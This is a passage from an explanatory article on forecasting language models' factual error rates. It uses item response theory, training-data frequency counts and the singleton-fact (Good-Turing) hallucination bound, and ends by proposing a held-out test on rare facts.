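None of the nine MMLU features measures how often the required fact appears in training data, which should matter more for factual recall. Page views only roughly indicate this frequency. *LMEnt* (2025) counted the training passages that mention both the subject and the answer, and found that this count tracked models' performance on PopQA better than page views did.

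*Popular but Wrong* (2025) likewise found that such counts were the best predictor of accuracy for films and songs, with partial correlations of up to 0.39, though not for basketball. Accuracy was also higher when the answer appeared in a larger share of the passages that mention the subject. If a film appears in 1,000 passages, 600 of which name its director and 50 its composer, the shares are 0.6 and 0.05. A tester could use this share to represent the type of relation in an explanatory model.

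These counts require the tester to know the answer, so they can't be used for most live questions. They also require access to the training data, which most developers don't publish, though counts from Wikipedia or an open collection of web pages are a reasonable substitute.

### Explaining ability as well as difficulty

An analyst can also predict the ability of a new model. Truong and colleagues did this for 67 models by assuming that ability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The predictions had an AUC of 0.82 on new models and questions, compared with 0.84 on the training data. But an AUC like this depends mostly on the questions' difficulties, so it is weak evidence that compute predicts ability well.

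Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, used features of both the model and the topic. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the references with an automatic service. For 16 models of known size, they fitted the chance that a reference had the exact title of a real paper:

P(real title) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(2.08 × log10(size) + 0.52 × log10(works) - 6.05)))

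In Rasch terms, a model's ability is 2.08 × log10(size), where size is in billions of parameters. A topic's difficulty is 6.05 - 0.52 × log10(works), where works is the number of publications on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research. Each tenfold increase in publications makes a topic about half a logit easier. A model with 70 billion parameters should give a real title 72 percent of the time for climate change, which has about 1.2 million publications, but 19 percent for preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32.

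The fit explained 60 percent of the variation across combinations of model and topic. Training accounts for some of the rest, since models of the same size differed by up to 0.23 on the study's main quality score, which runs from 0 to 1. The formula also gives every reference on a topic the same difficulty, so it can't distinguish a famous paper from an obscure one.

One of the researchers co-founded the checking service. Across 301 human ratings, the service never accepted a fabricated reference but failed to confirm 17 real ones. The conflict of interest therefore probably matters less than the narrow subject, since scholarly references may follow a different pattern from other facts.

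### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

Exam boards often ask teachers or other experts to judge how hard a question is, but such judgements are weak predictors of which questions are hard for language models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) fitted Rasch models to six datasets, each with answers from more than 4,000 language models. It compared the estimated difficulties with school grades, expert ratings and other measures that people associate with difficulty, such as the number of reasoning steps.

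Most of the correlations with difficulty were weak. The highest were 0.56 for answer length on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.49 for reasoning steps on GSM8K. Neither measure was dependable, since the correlation was -0.08 for reasoning steps on MATH and -0.28 for answer length on MMLU-Pro.

The difficulty estimates from the panel of models did carry over to new models. Kordi and colleagues tested Qwen3 models that were not in the panel, and their accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group of questions to the hardest.

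Some of these human measures are crude. A school grade shows when pupils learn a topic, not how many get a question wrong. The datasets also mostly test reasoning and school or academic subjects. But there's good reason to expect a gap for rare facts too, because people who live near a small shop know when it opened, while a model can learn the date only if somebody wrote it down.

A question's difficulty for humans may also be easier to predict from its text than its difficulty for models. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) tried to predict difficulty from the internal states of 60 language models as they processed mathematics and coding problems. The predictions correlated at about 0.88 with human difficulty labels for problems from an American mathematics competition, but were much less accurate for difficulties estimated from models' answers. A method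 that predicts human ratings well could therefore still predict a model's errors poorly.

### Language models as judges of difficulty

A tester could ask a language model how hard a question is. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* with 1,443 reading and writing questions of known difficulty for students, taken from a college admission test. The table gives results for a test set of 217 questions.

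| | Medium questions it called easy | Hard questions it called easy | Hard questions it called hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7% | 5% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 57% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 57% | 5% |

The newer models badly underrated the difficulty of the questions, probably because they found nearly all of them easy. More reasoning didn't help, and GPT-5 agreed best with the true difficulty levels at its lowest reasoning setting. On a slightly smaller set of questions, asking GPT-5 to respond as a weak student raised its agreement from 0.14 to 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. ConvBERT, a much smaller model trained on about 1,000 of the questions, did better than any of the prompted models.

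GPT-5 was much better at ordering the questions than at labelling them. Its labels had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the true levels, close to GPT-4.1's 0.50 at its default setting. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) found a similar pattern on 1,031 questions from Brazil's national school exam. The best of the ten models tested ordered the questions moderately well, but the models systematically underestimated difficulty. A tester who has calibrated some of the questions can correct such a bias by shifting and stretching the scale, which leaves the order unchanged.

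Both studies concern difficulty for students, so a tester who wants to forecast models' errors should train the judge on models' answers instead. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained a language model on records of which questions many models had answered correctly. The trained model predicted other models' successes as well as its own, and did better than models trained to predict only their own. It also predicted correctness better than the confidence that much larger models expressed in their own answers.

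## Predicting error rates on rare facts and on easy questions

A tester can use an IRT fit to forecast a model's error rate on a stated mix of questions. The tester needs to know the model's ability and the difficulty of each kind of question, which they can get from calibration or predict from features such as the subject's popularity. These forecasts are most reliable for questions of middling difficulty. They are less reliable for rare facts and very easy questions because they depend on parts of the curve that most tests barely measure.

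### From an ability to an error rate

To forecast an error rate, the tester averages the chance of a wrong answer over the difficulties expected in use:

expected error rate = w1 × (1 - P1) + w2 × (1 - P2) + ...

Each w is the share of questions at a given difficulty, and each P is the chance of a correct answer at that difficulty. Suppose model F has an ability of 1, with a standard error of 0.3, and its users ask three kinds of question.

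| Questions | Share | Average difficulty | Standard error of that average | Predicted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 50% | -1 | 0.1 | 12% |
| Less common facts | 30% | 1 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Rare facts | 20% | 3 | 0.5 | 88% |

The expected error rate is 0.5 × 11.9 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 88.1, or 38.6 percent.

To get an interval, we need to know how much the forecast changes with each input. In the Rasch model, a small change in ability or difficulty moves the error rate by p(1 - p) per logit, where p is the chance of success. Multiplying this by each group's share gives 5.2 points per logit for common facts, 7.5 for less common ones and 2.1 for rare ones. The error in F's ability affects all three groups, so it contributes 14.9 × 0.3, or 4.5 points. The errors in the difficulties contribute 0.5, 1.5 and 1.1 points. If these errors are unrelated, the square root of the sum of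 their squares gives a standard error of 4.8 points and a 95 percent interval from 29 to 48 percent. If the panel of models biased all three difficulties in the same direction, the interval would be 28 to 49 percent.

Predicting a group's error rate from its average difficulty can mislead if the questions vary a lot in difficulty. If the difficulties of the rare facts have a standard deviation of 1 around their average of 3, F's error rate on them is 84 percent rather than the 88 percent predicted from the average, because the easier questions add more right answers than the harder ones take away. Averaging the chances of error over individual questions, when possible, is therefore more accurate.

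The calculation so far assumes that F always answers. Suppose instead that it attempts 95 percent of the common questions, 80 percent of the less common ones and 50 percent of the rare ones. It will give wrong answers to 26.5 percent of all questions if it skips at random within each group, and to 20.1 percent if it skips only questions it would have got wrong. The true hallucination rate probably lies between the two, depending on how reliably F skips questions it would have got wrong.

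Testers don't have to trust the IRT formula on a benchmark where other models have already been scored. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fit a flexible curve that predicts a model's full score from its ability and its score on a short test. The fitted curve can correct for a badly shaped IRT curve, but only on that benchmark, so a forecast for a new mix of questions still needs the formula.

### Very hard questions

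The interval for F allows for errors in ability and difficulty but assumes the Rasch curve is correct. If questions about rare facts have a discrimination of 0.5 instead of 1, F's error rate at a difficulty of 3 is 73 percent rather than 88, so it answers more than twice as many correctly (27 percent instead of 12). This ratio grows with difficulty. At a difficulty of 5, F would answer 12 percent correctly instead of 2.

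Questions of medium difficulty provide little evidence about which curve is right. Suppose all questions have the same discrimination, and F takes 100 questions of difficulty 0.5 and 100 of difficulty 1.5. It should get 62 and 38 percent right if the discrimination is 1, and 56 and 44 percent if it is 0.5. The gap between the two scores is therefore 24 points or 12 points, and these gaps differ by less than two standard errors. A larger test could determine the discrimination of medium-difficulty questions, but questions about rare facts might have a different one.

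The usual checks of IRT models share this limitation. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) compared the Rasch model with richer ones on answers left out of the fit. The Rasch model predicted these answers best in three of four categories, and a 3PL was best in the fourth. However, the method selects questions that a language model gets right about half the time, so the result is little evidence of how well the IRT models predict answers to questions that the language model nearly always misses.

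Error rates are even harder to predict on questions that no model in the panel answers correctly. The estimated difficulty of such a question is finite only if the tester uses a prior, so the prior largely determines the forecast. This would be the case if 50 models of ability 0 all missed a question and the tester wanted to predict how a new model of ability 3 would do.

| Standard deviation of the prior on difficulty | Most probable difficulty | Predicted chance of an error |
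|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 45% |
| 2 | 3.9 | 71% |
| 3 | 4.6 | 83% |

The answers are the same in every row. They show that the question is hard for models of ability 0, but not how far its difficulty exceeds their ability.

Some of these questions are also broken. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, all twelve models missed the same 107 questions. One refers to a figure that isn't in the dataset, and another has a garbled correct option. In a third, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the keyed answer is to check the pulse. No clinician reviewed the questions, and the researchers only recommend such a review.

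In each of the three examples, the models all gave the same answer. Such agreement is a useful warning sign in factual tests too. If none of the models knows the year an obscure church was built, their wrong guesses should be scattered over many years. If they all give the same year and it is marked wrong, either the answer key is wrong or the models share a mistaken belief.

### Why rare facts are hard to forecast

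There is a theoretical reason to expect a different curve for rare facts. A model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can add two numbers it has never seen together, but it has to store each person's birthday separately because it can't work one out from the others.

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, treat learning such facts as a memory problem. A model has to distinguish a few true claims from a very large number of plausible false ones, with no pattern to help. They prove that when memory is limited, the most efficient strategy gives high confidence to some false claims, even if the training data contain every true claim and no errors.

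Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, calculate how many false claims must get through. If a model keeps an average of R units of information per fact and accepts every true claim, it must also accept at least this share of the false ones:

false claims accepted ≥ exp(-R)

The units are nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. With 3 nats per fact, the model would accept at least 5 percent of false claims, which for a birthday is about 18 of the 364 wrong dates. Accepting only one wrong date would take 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits, almost exactly the information needed to specify one of 365 dates. These figures are approximate because the formula holds in the limit where true claims are extremely rare.

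The minimum share of false claims that a model accepts falls steeply if it may reject some true ones. With 3 nats of memory per fact, a model that accepts only half of the true claims could in principle accept as few as 0.06 percent of the false ones. A model with limited memory can therefore avoid most hallucinations about rare facts, but only by declining many questions it could have answered.

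A tester can still estimate an average. If F correctly answers 20 of 100 questions about randomly chosen village churches, it would probably get about a fifth of the questions about other village churches right. But those results are weak evidence about which ones it would get right, or about how many questions on obscure court cases it would. Models of equal ability may get different rare facts right, so success on a rare fact probably depends less on general ability than success on a common one. In a 2PL model, that means rare facts have lower discrimination. The Rasch model would then predict too many errors for models whose ability is below the difficulty of the questions, and too few for models whose ability is above it.

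Learning rules can also compete with storing facts. Xu and colleagues trained small language models of several sizes on an artificial world of people and relationships, in which some facts followed from others (the mother of someone's father is their grandmother). They kept the number of facts in the training data fixed and increased the number of rules from 16 to 6,400. At a given size, models that had to learn more rules accepted more false claims about facts that didn't follow from any rule. The effect was smaller in larger models. The experiment was small and artificial, but it is a reason not to forecast errors on rare facts from an ability estimated mainly on reasoning tests.

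### Very easy questions

On easy questions, the Rasch model predicts almost no errors. A language model with an ability of 4 should get only 0.25 percent of questions of difficulty -2 wrong. Adding a ceiling of 0.98, which allows for a 2 percent chance of a slip on any question, raises the predicted error rate to 2.2 percent, about nine times as high.

| Difficulty | Error rate, no ceiling | Error rate, ceiling of 0.98 |
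|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 51% |
| 2 | 12% | 14% |
| 0 | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| -2 | 0.25% | 2.2% |

A tester would need about 10,000 questions of difficulty 4 to separate the two curves by two standard errors. On 300 questions of difficulty -2, the tester would expect about one error without the ceiling and seven with it. Adaptive tests rarely include questions this easy, so they provide almost no evidence about a ceiling.

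Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that strong models get some easy questions wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, they tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, written in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, they averaged 86 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4 percent.

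The lower score, 86 percent, shows how quickly small error rates add up for someone who needs every answer to be right, but it is not a better estimate of how often a model is wrong on one question. A model with a 3 percent error rate has only an 89 percent chance of getting four questions right if its errors are unrelated.

The same five models scored 100 percent when one success in several tries was enough. A model that lacked a skill would keep failing, so this suggests that the models had the necessary skills but didn't always apply them. A ceiling below 1 represents these lapses.

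These results don't establish the ceiling for factual questions, though. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and most of the rest of the exam tests skills such as following instructions and manipulating symbols. The exam also includes an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, so error rates on ordinary easy questions are probably lower. And a question that is easy for people, such as counting mugs, may be difficult for models, in which case the Rasch model would predict some errors anyway.

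To find the ceiling for factual recall, a tester could ask each model several hundred questions about very well-known facts, such as capital cities, and check every apparent error by hand. Models rarely get such questions wrong, so even a few mistakes in the answer key would hide the true error rate.

### Counting facts that appear once

Another approach to rare facts uses the training data instead of test answers. Researchers at OpenAI showed in 2025 that the share of facts appearing only once in the training data sets a minimum error rate for certain models. Their argument uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed, which I. J. Good published in 1953.

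Suppose a training set contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20 percent chance that the remaining statements don't include that person's birthday. One more statement from the same source should therefore have about a 20 percent chance of being about somebody new.

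A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained as an assistant. If the birthdays people ask it for follow the same distribution as those in its training data, about 20 percent of requests will be for birthdays it has never seen. Because it imitates its training text, it will usually answer these requests with a date, and with 365 to choose from, that date will almost always be wrong. Its overall error rate should therefore be at least about 20 percent.

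The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99 percent, is

error rate ≥ s - 2/E - (35 + 6 × ln(N))/√N - δ

where s is the share of facts seen once, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration, meaning a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true frequencies. In the birthday example, E is 364 and N is 100 million, so the minimum is 20 - 0.5 - 1.5, or 18 percent, less any miscalibration. With one million examples it would be only 8 percent, and with 10,000 the formula gives no useful minimum.

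This minimum is close to the highest that can be proved in general, because the same theorem shows that a perfectly calibrated model could have an error rate of about 20 percent in the birthday example. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which contains the first version of the bound, illustrates this with an imaginary program that memorises every fact it has seen and invents others at the right rate.

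The result assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so that knowing one answer doesn't help with another, and that each fact has a single wording. It also assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training data. The last assumption is that the data contains no errors, which is harmless because errors would probably make the model worse.

Many real facts aren't fully arbitrary. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that the original version treats every unseen statement as equally likely to be true, and they instead assume a set of plausible candidates, each with a reasonable chance of being true. They study scientific discovery, but the same reasoning applies to a person's country of birth, which a model can often guess from a surname. If such guesses were right 60 percent of the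 time, the 20 percent of questions about unseen people would produce an error rate of 8 percent rather than almost 20.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. The theory predicts an increase, but this one is only half as steep as the bound without its miscalibration term. They also found that the size of the effect varied too much between types of model and data to use the bound as an equation.

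They then showed that a model's hallucination rate can fall while the share of facts seen only once in training stays the same. Near the end of training a small language model on artificial biographies, they repeated 5 percent of the examples ten times. Hallucinations fell by about 40 percent because the model became overconfident about facts it had seen and therefore produced fewer doubtful statements.

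### Why the bound doesn't cover chatbots

The most important condition is that the model is a calibrated base model. Almost every model people use has had further training, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that these models needn't obey the bound. An assistant that says it doesn't know can have a hallucination rate far below the share of facts seen once. In one of their experiments, four leading models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers.

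Further training can also make confident errors more common. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their assistant versions on 22,267 factual questions. The base models gave a wrong answer with a probability of at least 95 percent on 0.2 to 0.5 percent of the questions, and the assistants did so on 2.5 to 9.3 percent. In about two thirds of these assistant errors, the model invented the same answer when asked again, so asking twice won't catch them, at least in small models like these.

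The bound and an IRT forecast therefore answer different questions, and they need different information.

| | IRT forecast | Share of facts seen once |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed | Answers from a panel of models, and difficulties for the rare facts | Counts of each fact in the training data, and the model's miscalibration |
| Result | An estimate for one model on any stated mix | A minimum for base models, on questions distributed like the training data |
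| Main weakness | The curve may be wrong outside the calibrated range | Further training can move the error rate in either direction |

Usually only the developer can count facts in the training data, and even the developer would have to recognise the same fact in many different wordings. The bound also applies to the average error rate over all questions, common and rare, so it doesn't give the rate on rare ones alone. It is mainly useful for explaining why base models make up rare facts, and an outside tester will seldom be able to use it for forecasting.

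### The missing test

No published study seems to have fitted an IRT model to common facts and then checked its predictions on rarer ones. Shang and colleagues come closest, but they held out questions at random within each scenario, so the test questions were about as rare as the training questions. Kordi and colleagues sorted questions by Rasch difficulty, but did so to study whether training a model on questions of one difficulty helps it with questions of another.

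Existing data allow a very rough version of the test. Braslavski and colleagues measured the share of GPT-5's statements that Wikipedia supported for well-known, middling and obscure subjects. We can convert the first two shares to logits, assume that the logit changes by the same amount between middling and obscure subjects, and compare the predicted share for obscure subjects with the measured one.

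| | Unsupported, well-known | Unsupported, middling | Forecast for obscure | Actual for obscure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 26% | 37% | 50% | 50% |
| Car models | 23% | 28% | 34% | 37% |
| Natural disasters | 12% | 15% | 19% | 37% |

The forecast is almost exact for rivers and close for cars, but for disasters the actual rate is about twice the forecast. This isn't a fair test of IRT, because there are so few well-known disasters and the steps between the groups are unequal. Still, it shows that a method can predict well on one subject and badly on another, so a proper test should cover several.

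A proper test would start with perhaps 2,000 questions on five or six subjects, each with a measure of rarity that doesn't depend on the models' answers, such as the number of web pages that mention both the subject and the answer. The tester would set aside the rarest fifth, fit the IRT model to the rest, and then check its forecasts of error rates.

The first forecast uses no answers to the rare questions. The tester estimates how difficulty changes with rarity among the common questions, extends that relationship to the rare ones and predicts each model's error rate on them. The second forecast estimates the difficulty of the rare questions from a panel of models' answers, then predicts how a new model will do on them from its answers to the common ones. If only the second forecast succeeds, the problem is in predicting difficulty. If both fail, ability on common facts probably predicts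 ability on rare ones poorly, or the item response curve has the wrong shape.

The tester should then ask every model the rare questions, with an instruction to answer all of them, and check how often the actual error rate falls inside the forecast's 95 percent interval. That interval has to allow for sampling error in the test itself, which adds a standard error of 2 percentage points with 400 questions and an error rate of 80 percent. It would help to repeat the test with a random fifth of the questions held out. If the forecasts work for the random fifth but not for the rarest fifth, the failure comes from extrapolation. Holding out the most common fifth would test extrapolation to easy questions in the same way.

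A complicated forecasting method is worth using only if it is more accurate than a simple baseline, such as assuming that the error rate on the rarest questions equals the rate on the rarest group in the calibration set.

### Sampling rare facts directly

It is hard to do better than the obvious alternative, which is to write some questions about rare facts and grade the model's answers.

The Rasch forecast for F on rare facts was an error rate of 88 percent. The standard error of that forecast is 6 percentage points, given standard errors of 0.3 for F's ability and 0.5 for the difficulty. Testing F on a random sample of 28 rare-fact questions would give an equally precise estimate that doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. With 400 questions, the standard error would be 1.6 points.

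Most of the work is in making the answer key. Somebody has to find a reliable source for each obscure fact and make sure that only one answer is right. If that takes ten minutes per question, 400 questions take about 67 hours, but the same questions can be used to test every model as long as they don't leak. The held-out test needs these keys too, along with answers from a panel of models. A panel of 50 models answering 2,000 questions each has to produce 100,000 answers, while testing one model directly takes 400.

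If IRT passed the held-out test, later testers could forecast a new model's error rate on rare questions instead of asking them. This would save little, since the model would otherwise have to give only a few hundred short answers. Forecasts would save more work in subjects for which nobody has written questions, because testers would not need to make a new answer key.

Testers can reduce that work by generating questions from a database. Huang and colleagues used 12,509 questions from PopQA and graded the answers automatically against lists of accepted names. With this many questions, they could see how errors changed with the subject's popularity. Confident errors were most common for subjects with 10 to 10,000 page views a month, not for the most obscure ones. A forecast that assumed confident errors rise steadily with rarity would have missed this. However, a database covers only the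 kinds of fact that somebody chose to record, and its mistakes become errors in the answer key.

Direct sampling requires more questions at the easy end, where errors are rare. If a model answers 300 easy questions without a mistake, its true error rate could be as high as 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below 0.25 percent would take about 1,200 questions without a mistake. The answer keys are easy to write, though, because the facts are well known.

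Directly sampling questions about obscure rivers doesn't give the error rate for obscure court cases, and the result applies only to the model and instructions tested. The best plan is probably to combine direct sampling with IRT. A tester can include 50 to 100 questions about rare facts and several hundred very easy questions from each main subject in the calibration set, report the measured error rates for those groups, and use the IRT curve only for the difficulties in between.
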